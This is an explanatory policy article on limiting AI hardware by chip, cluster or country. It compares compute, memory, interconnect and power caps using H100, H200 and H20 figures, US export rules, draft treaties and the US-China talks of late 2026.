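# Limiting AI hardware by chip, by cluster or by country

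## What would AI hardware limits measure, and at what levels could they apply?

A limit on AI hardware caps the computer chips that companies and governments use to train and run AI models. Rule-makers focus on hardware because inspectors can count it. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board contrasts hardware with data and algorithms, which anyone can copy, and adds that a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. No treaty limiting AI hardware is in force, but there are US export rules, some thresholds in domestic law and draft agreements by researchers.

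A limit on AI hardware could measure four quantities: the speed of the chips' arithmetic, their memory, the links between them, and the power they draw. A ceiling on any of these can apply to each chip, to each cluster (a group of chips networked to work on one task) or to everything a country holds. Under a ceiling per chip, a country can buy as many permitted chips as it can afford. Under a ceiling per cluster, it can build any number of permitted clusters and perhaps find ways to make them work together. A national ceiling stops the country from adding chips or clusters without limit, but the country can still put its whole allowance into one enormous cluster.

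### The four quantities

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. To run or train the model, a chip repeatedly multiplies those weights by other numbers and adds up the results. Each multiplication or addition of numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can perform per second (FLOP/s).

That rate depends on how long the numbers are. A chip typically processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a figure in FLOP/s means little without the format. US export rules correct for this with total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed by the length of the numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers, gives the formula as TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the number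 of paired multiply-and-add steps a chip performs per second, in trillions, and the 2 counts both operations in each pair. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that has become the field's standard point of comparison, performs 989 trillion FLOP/s (989 TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes that half the numbers are zeros the chip can skip; the formula leaves that assumption out. Policy writers often state computing power in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would match it.

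The table compares the H100 and H200, using Nvidia's published specifications for the large-server versions. The H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

| Quantity | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, 16-bit numbers | 989 TFLOP/s | 989 TFLOP/s |
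| TPP | 15,824 | 15,824 |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| Direct links to other chips | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 700 W | 700 W |

By TPP these are the same chip. In memory they are far apart, and a rule that counts only arithmetic misses the difference entirely.

Memory here means high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. Its capacity limits how large a model a chip can hold. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each needs 2,000 GB just to store the weights, which is the full memory of 25 H100s. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which the processor can read from memory. It matters most when a model is answering users, because producing each new fragment of text usually means reading through the weights again. With a 70 GB model, an H100 can read the weights about 48 times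 a second and an H200 about 69 times.

Interconnect is the general name for the links that carry data between chips. When many chips train one model, they must keep exchanging results, and slow links leave them idle. Inside a server, Nvidia's NVLink gives each H100 900 GB/s, or 450 GB/s each way. Between servers, each chip usually has a network connection of 400 gigabits per second. A byte is eight bits, so this is 50 GB/s each way, a ninth of NVLink's speed. Treaty drafts and regulations tend to state network speeds in gigabits and chip makers in gigabytes, so it is easy to be wrong by a factor of eight.

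Power, finally, is the rate at which the hardware uses electricity. A hundred thousand H100s draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so a fixed limit in megawatts permits more computing as chips improve. But electricity use at that scale is hard to hide. The UN Scientific Advisory Board names operations per second, memory and the connection of multiple devices as ways to quantify computing power, and lists energy consumption among the things that verifiers could track.

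### From the die to the country

The smallest unit of AI hardware is the die, a single piece of silicon. Manufacturers mount one or more dies in a package with the HBM, and most people mean the package when they say "a chip". The H100 has one processor die, while Nvidia's later B200 has two in the same package, so a rule that sets a limit "per chip" must specify whether it means the die or the package.

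Eight H100 packages normally go into one server, and several servers fill a rack. Nvidia's fast NVLink connections once linked packages only within a server, but in the newer NVL72 design they link all 72 packages in a rack. An ordinary data-centre network joins racks into a cluster. A site may hold one or more clusters, and the national total is the sum over all sites.

The chip level sits near the bottom of this ladder and the national level at the top. The cluster level covers nearly everything in between, and existing texts set it at very different sizes. The 2025 draft treaty starts at 16 H100-equivalents, which is two servers. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips requires a licence above 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President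 Trump revoked in January 2025, required cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). At the H100's 16-bit speed, that takes about 101,000 chips, more than 6,000 times the draft treaty's threshold.

It is also unclear where a cluster ends. Two halls on one campus may not share a network, and training methods that need little communication could let separate sites work on one model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats this as the core problem with exempting small clusters from monitoring, since a developer might combine them for a large training run. The November rule is meant to address this by adding up "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads.

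A national total also requires a decision about whose chips count. Chips on a country's soil, chips its companies own and chips its companies rent abroad give three different totals. The November rule offers one answer, which is to go by the customer. It applies to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides enough computing power to a company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is. The threshold is set for a cluster, but the customer's nationality determines whether the rule applies.

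### Joint limits

Since the four quantities can partly substitute for one another, several proposals limit more than one at a time. A joint limit sets several ceilings on the same chip, cluster or country, which complies only if it is under all of them. The ceiling it reaches first is the binding limit.

Under the draft treaty, for example, a set of chips becomes a "covered chip cluster", subject to the treaty's controls, if either its computing capacity or its memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of 253,184 and, at 80 GB each, 1,280 GB of memory. A cluster of H100s reaches both limits at the sixteenth chip. H200s have the same computing capacity as H100s but 141 GB of memory each, so memory is the binding limit. Nine H200s hold 1,269 GB and a tenth would take the total to 1,410 GB, so a builder who wants to stay outside the controls has to stop at nine, with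 only 56% of the permitted computing capacity. A limit on computing capacity alone would allow sixteen.

The treaty's definition joins its two thresholds with "or", which makes them a joint limit, since a cluster must stay below both to fall outside the definition. Executive Order 14110 used "and", so its reporting duty applied only to clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second and also had networking above 100 gigabits per second. A cluster with slower networking fell outside the rule no matter how many chips it contained.

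### Limits on hardware and thresholds for training runs

Most of the numbers in current AI law measure the total computation used to train one model, not the speed of the hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, allows for thresholds on either total compute, in FLOP, or processing speed, in FLOP/s. The two kinds of threshold lead to very different rules.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and counts later fine-tuning together with the original run. Under both laws, a developer that crosses the threshold takes on duties but may keep training.

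Total computation (FLOP) equals speed (FLOP/s) multiplied by the seconds the hardware runs. The next table shows how long hardware exactly at each of the three cluster thresholds above would take to reach the EU and California figures, running at full speed on 16-bit numbers. Real training runs operate well below full speed, so they would take perhaps two or three times as long.

| Cluster threshold | Speed | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
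|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty (16 H100s) | 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 20 years | 200 years |
| US remote-access rule (about 758 H100s) | 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s | 154 days | 4.2 years |
| Executive Order 14110 (about 101,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP/s | 28 hours | 12 days |

A limit on hardware therefore limits training only if developers are unwilling to train for longer. A Chinese company renting just under 12 million TPP could pass the EU's 10^25 threshold in about a year of realistic running, without any licence. The draft treaty's hardware limit is low enough that training for longer hardly helps.

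Training thresholds and hardware limits also require different information. A training threshold depends on someone reporting what a set of chips did, and Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. A hardware limit applies to physical objects, which exist whether or not anyone files a report. It is also blunter, because it restricts chips that train frontier systems along with chips that serve customers or run climate models, uses that a training threshold does not restrict. Executive Order 14110 included both kinds of rule, one for developers and one for cloud companies.

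### Where talks between the US and China stand

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have a dialogue on AI but no agreement on hardware. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments set up what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and agreed on a channel for AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The White House did not define an incident, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote at the time that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

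Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the agenda on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and he confirmed the direct channel for serious incidents. These measures concern models and communication, and none of them caps chips.

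Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. In the same briefing Trump said he would keep pushing for data centres in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with any ceiling on the American total.

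The United States has meanwhile continued to restrict China's access to AI hardware unilaterally. The remote-access rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. It also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. That Biden-era regulation would have capped how much computing power many countries could import, but the Trump administration had already declined to enforce it. Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new rule. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

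## How do compute, memory, interconnect and power substitute for one another?

A builder limited in one hardware quantity can often make up for it with another. If the permitted chips are slow, a larger number of them can do the same arithmetic. If each chip has too little memory for a model, the model can be split across several. Interconnect is harder to replace, because adding chips doesn't make the connection between any two of them faster.

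### What adds up across chips

FLOP/s, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and power are additive, meaning that the total for a group of chips is the sum of the individual chips' figures. Ten H100s perform 9,890 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, hold 800 GB, read memory at 33.5 TB/s and draw up to 7 kW.

Memory bandwidth can be added up across chips, so analysts can state a total for a country or for the world. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, multiplied the number of AI chips shipped since 2022 by the memory bandwidth of each and estimated a total of about 70 million TB/s (90% interval 68 to 75 million), growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. Nvidia reports sales of the H100 and H200 together, although the two have different memory, so Epoch AI had to estimate the mix from press reports and company statements. FLOP/s can be added up in the same way. Epoch AI's *Trends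 in AI* (2026) puts the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

The total bandwidth of a group of chips measures how much work they can do if the work splits into independent parts. Seventy million TB/s is a rough guide to how many people the world's chips could serve at once. But using all of them would not get one person an answer millions of times faster, because the chips would have to exchange intermediate results at every step.

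Adding chips can make up for slow links only up to a point. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled how large a training run can become before data movement is the main constraint. They point out that a cluster's total network bandwidth grows at most in proportion to the number of chips, while the data that each chip must send and receive grows as developers divide the work more finely. For a fixed model, the links therefore become the bottleneck at some cluster size.

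The time for one exchange is

exchange time = data ÷ link bandwidth.

A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each is 200 GB, or 1,600 gigabits. Sending it takes 1.6 seconds at 1 terabit per second and 160 seconds at 10 gigabits per second. If the chips compute for 10 seconds between exchanges and cannot compute while sending, they spend 86% of their time computing with the faster link and 6% with the slower one. Adding chips at either end of a shared line doesn't shorten the transfer. But if a thousand chips each had their own 400-gigabit-per-second connection to a partner, they could move the 200 GB in 4 milliseconds. Low-communication training instead has the chips exchange results less often.

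Data also arrives only after a delay, called latency, which extra bandwidth does not shorten. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put it at about a microsecond for a single message on a good data-centre network.

### Two invented chips

The chips in the next table are hypothetical, with round numbers to make the trade-offs easy to follow. The sections on chip, cluster and country limits use the same chips. Compute is given in PFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers.

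| Quantity | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 PFLOP/s | 0.5 PFLOP/s |
| Memory capacity | 160 GB | 120 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Power | 1,000 W | 500 W |
| Speed per watt | 2 TFLOP/s | 1 TFLOP/s |
| Memory bandwidth per watt | 4 GB/s | 8 GB/s |

Chip B has a real counterpart in the H20, which Nvidia designed to stay under US export thresholds. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, puts the H20 at 296 TFLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, 15% of the H100's 1,979. Yet an earlier IFP analysis found the H20 about 20% faster than the H100 at inference, which means running a finished model. This may be because the H20 reads its memory 19% faster. Nvidia's specifications list 4 TB/s for the H20 and 3.35 TB/s for the H100.

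### Training leans on arithmetic

The shortest possible training time is

time ≥ total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Suppose a developer wants to train with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. It needs about 16,000 of chip A or 64,000 of chip B. In arithmetic the substitution is exact, four for one. The chip B cluster draws 32 MW instead of 16 MW, and its owner has to connect four times as many chips.

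Memory bandwidth matters less in training because a chip uses each weight many times per read. Developers feed in text in large batches, so a chip loads a block of weights and applies it to thousands of tokens (pieces of text, usually part of a word). Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that an H100 can do about 299 multiply-and-add steps on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. At that ratio, multiplying two square matrices keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy only if the matrices are at least about 900 numbers on each side. Training normally uses matrices well above this size. For Falcon-180B, a large open model, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate multiplications of 12,288 by 6,144 by 2,048. By their formula, an H100 would take roughly a fifth as long to move that data as to do the arithmetic.

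Links between chips are a more serious constraint. Developers can divide training by giving groups of chips different text, by cutting up the matrices of weights, by placing different layers of the model on different chips, or by separating the "experts" in a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its weights for each token). Every method requires the chips to exchange data, and in large clusters combining them is more efficient than relying on any one. Once link bandwidth is the bottleneck, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Doubling the chips then raises total speed by a factor of only 1.6 or 1.7, and doubling the speed takes about 2.5 to 2.8 times as many chips. This is inefficient, but a rich builder could afford it. If latency is the bottleneck, extra chips add no speed.

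In a simulation of three-month training runs, ordinary H100 clusters began to lose utilisation at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Connecting the whole cluster at NVLink speed raised that threshold to 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Latency ruled out runs much beyond 10^31 FLOP.

These are rough estimates from a model that ignores hardware failures. The first threshold rises from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP if developers can process much more text in each training step. The 2024 paper put 10^28 FLOP at about 100 times the largest training run at that time. If runs keep growing fivefold a year, the trend Epoch AI reports, they would reach around 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026, still below the threshold.

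The margin looks thinner for a builder with slower links. In the paper's simplified formula, the threshold rises with the fourth power of network speed, so halving the speed cuts the threshold by a factor of 16, to a little over 10^27 FLOP. Taken at face value, this means a fairly modest restriction on networking would already affect the largest training runs. But the formula is so sensitive to its inputs that it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

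When the interconnect is adequate, a developer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, at a higher cost. IFP estimates that a Chinese developer would pay about 50% more to match a training cluster of B300s, Nvidia's best chip at the end of 2025, using H200s. An eight-chip B300 server performs 36 PFLOP/s on 8-bit numbers and an H200 server 16, so the developer needs 2.25 times as many servers. At the median cloud rents IFP collected, $41.24 an hour for a B300 server and $22.58 for an H200 server, the servers alone cost only 23% more.

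Just over half of the H200 cluster's extra cost comes from networking. IFP assumes that servers make up 71% of the B300 cluster's cost, networking between them 19% and energy 10%, and that networking costs grow with the number of chips. If the B300 cluster costs 100, the H200 servers cost about 87, their networking 43 and their energy 15, for a total of 145.

### Generating text leans on memory

Because a chip normally rereads the model's weights for every token, its arithmetic units sit badly underused during inference, as *A3C3* (2026), a paper on designing algorithms and chips together, explains. The ceiling on speed for a single stream of text is

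tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

On a model that reads 100 GB per token, chips A and B both reach at most 40 tokens per second, even though chip A does arithmetic four times as fast.

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) separates inference into two phases. In "prefill", the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once, which resembles training and is often limited by arithmetic speed. In "decode", the chip writes the answer one token at a time and is limited by memory. The paper reports that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

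A company that serves many users can use the idle arithmetic by answering them together. It reads the weights once and applies them to every conversation in the batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, writes the time per token as the longer of two times:

time per token = max(bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth, FLOP per token × batch size ÷ FLOP/s).

If the 100 GB model stores its weights as 16-bit numbers, it has 50 billion of them and needs about 100 billion FLOP per token. The time spent on arithmetic then equals the time spent reading the weights from memory at 500 simultaneous conversations on chip A and 125 on chip B. Up to those sizes, adding a conversation does not slow the others. At those sizes, chip A produces 20,000 tokens per second and chip B produces 5,000, so chip A recovers its full fourfold advantage.

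Both chips would run out of memory before they got there. A model keeps a record of each conversation, called the KV cache, to avoid reprocessing the earlier text for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, and the chip has to read it along with the weights. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a paper on the next decade of AI hardware, says inference is "largely memory bound" because of this growing traffic and the number of weights. Suppose each conversation's cache takes 0.5 GB, another invented figure.

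| With the 100 GB model in memory | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Memory left for conversations | 60 GB | 20 GB |
| Conversations that fit | 120 | 40 |
| Data read per step | 160 GB | 120 GB |
| Tokens per second, each conversation | 25 | 33 |
| Tokens per second, all conversations | 3,000 | 1,333 |
| Share of arithmetic speed in use | 15% | 27% |

Chip A now serves 2.25 times as many tokens as chip B, entirely because of its larger memory. With 160 GB, chip B would also serve 3,000 tokens per second, with 40% of its arithmetic speed unused. The H100 and H200 show a similar effect. They are equally fast at arithmetic, but IFP notes that Nvidia claims up to twice the inference performance for the H200, although its memory bandwidth is only about 40% higher. On a 70-billion-weight model, the H100 had little memory left for conversations after loading the weights.

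*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of chip designs, claims that the constraints ahead are memory and software, "not a shortage of compute". That is plausible for serving users but less so for training, where arithmetic speed is still the main limit.

#### Splitting one answer across several chips

A company can produce a single stream faster by splitting the model across several chips, because their memory bandwidth adds up and each chip reads only its own share of the weights. The chips must then combine their results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes time. Erdil gives an approximate formula for the total time. The next table applies it to each of the two invented chips, assuming a model with 80 layers, four exchanges per layer and a one-microsecond delay per hop between chips.

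| Chips sharing the model | Tokens per second for one stream |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 |
| 4 | 145 |
| 18 | 289 |
| 100 | 166 |

Eighteen chips have 18 times the memory bandwidth of one chip but deliver only about seven times the speed. Adding more chips slows the answer down, because the communication delays between chips grow faster than the time spent reading memory shrinks. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, Erdil calculates a best case of 234 tokens per second on 26 H100s. The fastest provider on Nvidia hardware reached about 150 in the 2024 data he used, so the simple formula is accurate to within a factor of two.

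Erdil concludes that for inference at scale, delays between chips matter more than memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson also rank latency above link bandwidth for decode, since its messages are small and frequent. These findings are consistent with the papers that put memory first, because latency limits a provider that wants the fastest possible answers, while memory limits one that wants the cheapest tokens.

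Slow links between chips hurt inference more when users need quick replies. IFP cites Nvidia's finding that H200s use a 3.5 times smaller share of their arithmetic speed when a large mixture-of-experts model that must answer quickly runs on 64 poorly networked chips instead of 8. Industry experts told IFP that H200s without a large NVLink network typically deliver 2.5 to 5 times less inference per dollar than Nvidia's newer chips on such models. The experts saw little or no penalty on dense models and small mixture-of-experts models.

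#### Software and cheaper memory

The number of bytes read per token depends partly on software. Storing weights as 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers halves the bytes read and so doubles the maximum number of tokens per second. IFP points out that the H200 also benefits, although it cannot do arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, because it can store the weights in 4 bits and calculate in 8.

Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic by using a fraction of their weights for each token, but the hardware must still hold all of them. They also read less from memory, but this saving shrinks as a chip serves more users at once. If a model uses one expert in 16 for each token, a chip serving a single user reads a sixteenth of the expert weights. With 100 users in the batch, Erdil's formula implies that it reads 99.8% of them, since almost every expert is needed by at least one user.

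Ordinary server memory can replace HBM for capacity but hardly for bandwidth. In Ma and Patterson's approximate figures, one stack of HBM4, the newest generation, holds 48 GB, delivers 1,638 GB/s and draws 40 W. A module of DDR5, the standard memory in servers, holds 64 GB and delivers 51 GB/s for 12 W. One module therefore matches the stack's capacity, but matching its bandwidth takes 32 modules and about 385 W. Memory makers are also developing high-bandwidth flash, which Ma and Patterson expect to hold 512 GB per stack and to read as fast as HBM4. It wears out with repeated writing, so it would suit a model's weights but not its KV caches. A limit that counted only HBM would not cover this flash.

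Training now also involves inference. Developers run models to generate training data, for example, or to let a model attempt problems and learn from the results. IFP argued in 2025 that this made chips such as the H20 important for developing frontier models, and proposed that US export rules also control memory bandwidth.

### Which limit binds

Under a joint limit on additive quantities, the number of chips a builder may have is the smallest of several quotients:

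chips allowed = min(cap₁ ÷ specification₁, cap₂ ÷ specification₂, …), rounded down.

The memory limit in the draft treaty's cluster threshold allows a builder at most nine H200s. If the treaty also capped the chips' total power at 5 kW, the builder could use only seven H100s or seven H200s, since each chip draws 700 W, and power would become the binding limit. Seven H200s hold 987 GB of memory and seven H100s hold 560 GB, so the builder would choose the H200s and get 76% more memory.

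Link speed does not fit into this formula because a country does not have a stock of it to divide among its chips. A rule can set a maximum speed, and whether a chip or network complies does not depend on how many of them there are.

Builders can also mix chip designs, as long as the total across all chips stays under each ceiling. Combining chips that have fast arithmetic and little memory with chips that have slow arithmetic and a lot of memory could reach both ceilings, while either design alone would reach only one.

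The binding limit can change as chips develop. According to IFP, a B300 server has 2.25 times the arithmetic speed of an H200 server and 1.67 times its memory bandwidth. If a rule capped both so that H200s reached the two caps together, B300s would reach the arithmetic cap first and leave about a quarter of the memory bandwidth allowance unused.

### Why a power limit loosens every year

A power limit caps a builder's total FLOP/s at the permitted power multiplied by the hardware's FLOP/s per watt. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading chips had doubled about every two years. At that time, the H100 delivered up to 1.4 TFLOP/s per watt on 16-bit numbers, and Meta's in-house MTIA chip up to 2.1. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which has entries up to September 2026, still gives an improvement of roughly 40% a year.

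Suppose a rule caps the power of a country's AI chips at 100 MW, and the country starts with H100s and replaces them as better chips appear. The last column assumes 40% utilisation.

| Years after the cap | FLOP/s under 100 MW | Time to train with 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 20 days |
| 5 | 7.6 × 10^20 | 4 days |
| 10 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 17 hours |

The cap would have to fall by about 29% a year to keep the amount of arithmetic constant. A fixed cap would still slow growth considerably. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and that the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

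The 40% figure is an average over generations of chips, and it covers only arithmetic. By IFP's figures for server power, replacing H200s with B200s, the first of Nvidia's next generation, under a fixed power cap raises 8-bit speed by 60% but memory bandwidth by only 19%. A power limit would therefore loosen faster for training than for generating text. The B300 improves on neither figure, because its server has the same 8-bit speed and memory bandwidth as the B200's and draws slightly more power. But it is three times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones. IFP found in December 2025 that developers had not yet worked out how to use that speed in training. If they do, the same hardware will do up to three times as much arithmetic on the same power.

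A rule-maker would also have to decide whether to count the power used by the whole site or only by the processors. Epoch AI estimates that processors use about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, with the rest going to cooling, networking and other equipment. A 100 MW cap on a whole site would therefore leave about 40 MW for the processors. An operator who raised that share to 50% would gain a quarter more computing power from chips of the same efficiency.

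## What happens when the limits apply to each chip?

If a treaty capped every chip at 0.5 PFLOP/s, companies could buy chip B but not chip A. A builder who had planned a cluster of 10,000 chip As could buy 40,000 chip Bs instead. An EFLOP/s is 1,000 PFLOP/s, and a petabyte (PB) is a million GB.

| Quantity | 10,000 of chip A | 40,000 of chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, 16-bit numbers | 20 EFLOP/s | 20 EFLOP/s |
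| Memory capacity | 1.6 PB | 4.8 PB |
| Memory bandwidth | 40 PB/s | 160 PB/s |
| Power | 10 MW | 20 MW |

The cap has not reduced the cluster's total arithmetic. The permitted cluster also has three times the memory and four times the memory bandwidth, so it is better at generating text than the one the treaty ruled out. But it needs another 10 MW of power and has four times as many chips to house and connect. US officials met a similar problem with supercomputer controls in the 1990s, when buyers could link permitted machines together.

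### What the extra chips cost

The most detailed public estimate of this cost concerns the B30A, a chip that Nvidia reportedly planned for the Chinese market. Nvidia's B300 has two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM. The B30A would have had one die and four stacks, giving it half the arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost 24% more than a B300 cluster with the same total speed and memory bandwidth.

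The B30A cluster needs twice as many chips. IFP assumed that a B30A server would cost 55% as much as a B300 server and draw a little under half the power. The builder would then spend 1.1 times as much on servers, twice as much on networking and 0.8 times as much on energy. With the cost shares IFP also used for the H200 (71% servers, 19% networking, 10% energy), the total is

0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24.

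Networking makes up about four-fifths of the extra cost. IFP describes these as high-level estimates, and it inferred the server prices from those of the H20 and H200. Nobody has been able to check them against a real cluster, because President Trump decided in November 2025 not to let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips, which include the B30A, to China. IFP's corresponding estimate is about 50% for the H200, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened to case-by-case licensing.

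Applying the same cost shares to the invented chips gives a rough price for a stricter cap. If a chip B server costs a quarter as much as a chip A server, the builder spends the same on servers, four times as much on networking and twice as much on energy, for a total of 1.67 times the original cost. If each halving of the chip also adds 10% to the server bill, as in the B30A estimate, the total is about 1.8 times. If each chip had a tenth of the original speed, the network alone would cost nearly twice as much as the whole original cluster. That network estimate is probably too high, since a slower chip produces data more slowly and can use a cheaper connection. Still, these figures suggest that the cost of a chip limit rises steeply only when the limit is far below what manufacturers can build.

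### A chip designed around the limit

A manufacturer can also redesign a chip to reduce only the quantity the rule limits. Nvidia did this with the H20, cutting its arithmetic speed but keeping the fast memory, whereas the B30A would have halved every specification. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in November 2023 that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference, based on the models and software of the time.

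IFP's price estimates from 2025 show how differently the two designs affect a buyer. The last two rows give the price divided by the server's performance.

| Eight-chip server | B300 | B30A | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated price | $530,000 | $293,000 | $150,000 |
| Speed, 8-bit numbers | 36 PFLOP/s | 18 PFLOP/s | 2.4 PFLOP/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 64 TB/s | 32 TB/s | 32 TB/s |
| Price per PFLOP/s | $14,700 | $16,300 | $63,300 |
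| Price per TB/s | $8,300 | $9,200 | $4,700 |

The H20 costs more than four times as much as the B300 per unit of arithmetic performance, but only a little over half as much per unit of memory bandwidth. These ratios are approximate because the prices include Nvidia's profit margins, which may differ between markets. Still, a limit on arithmetic alone seems to have left Chinese companies with a cheap way to run models.

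IFP reported in April 2025 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had responded to the per-chip limits by ordering at least $16 billion worth of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips. Together those chips would do as much arithmetic as 200,000 H100s, about the number of chips then installed at Colossus. Their combined memory bandwidth would equal that of 1.6 million H100s.

Chinese companies may also have used H20s for training. A Tencent code repository mentions them in connection with Hunyuan-Large, a model that reportedly took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but its instructions cover only fine-tuning. IFP calculates that the full training run would have taken four to nine months on 2,700 H20s. With ten times as many chips, it would take two to four weeks if the connections between them were fast enough.

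IFP made two proposals for closing the gap. The US could restrict any data-centre chip packaged with the types of HBM it already restricts when sold separately, or it could add memory bandwidth to the quantities it measures. The first would reuse existing definitions, and the second would make it easier to adjust the threshold later. Either would stop sales of the H20, but a memory bandwidth cap on its own, like the cap on arithmetic, would encourage buyers to make up the difference by buying more chips.

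### What counts as one chip

If a cap applies to each die, it either permits both the B300 and the B30A or bans both, because a B300 is in effect two B30As in one package. A manufacturer could then put eight permitted dies in one package, joined by very short and fast connections. If the cap applies to each package, every added die uses up part of it. If it applies to each circuit board, the eight packages on a server board share one allowance, and the rule becomes a limit on very small clusters.

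US export rules use the "integrated circuit" as their unit, which in practice means the package. For example, a rule on chip-design software in the Federal Register (2025) refers to several dies built into one "multi-chip" integrated circuit, including chiplets, which are small dies designed to work together. A companion entry, 4A090, covers computers and boards that contain a restricted chip, so the chip stays controlled when it is mounted on a board.

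The entry for AI chips, 3A090, has two paragraphs on processors, .a and .b, which took their current form in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Both use TPP together with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor dies in square millimetres. Only dies made with advanced manufacturing processes count towards the area, so a manufacturer can't lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap silicon made with older processes.

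| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| .a | 4,800 or more | any |
| .a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| .b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| .b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip falls under the entry if it meets any one row. The entry includes density because a manufacturer could otherwise escape a TPP limit by dividing a chip into smaller ones. For example, a chip with a TPP of 16,000 and an 800 mm² die has a density of 20. Dividing it into four gives 200 mm² chips with a TPP of 4,000 each. These are under the 4,800 TPP limit, but their density is still 20, so the second row covers them. The manufacturer would have to divide the original chip into eleven, each with a TPP of about 1,450, to get under every row.

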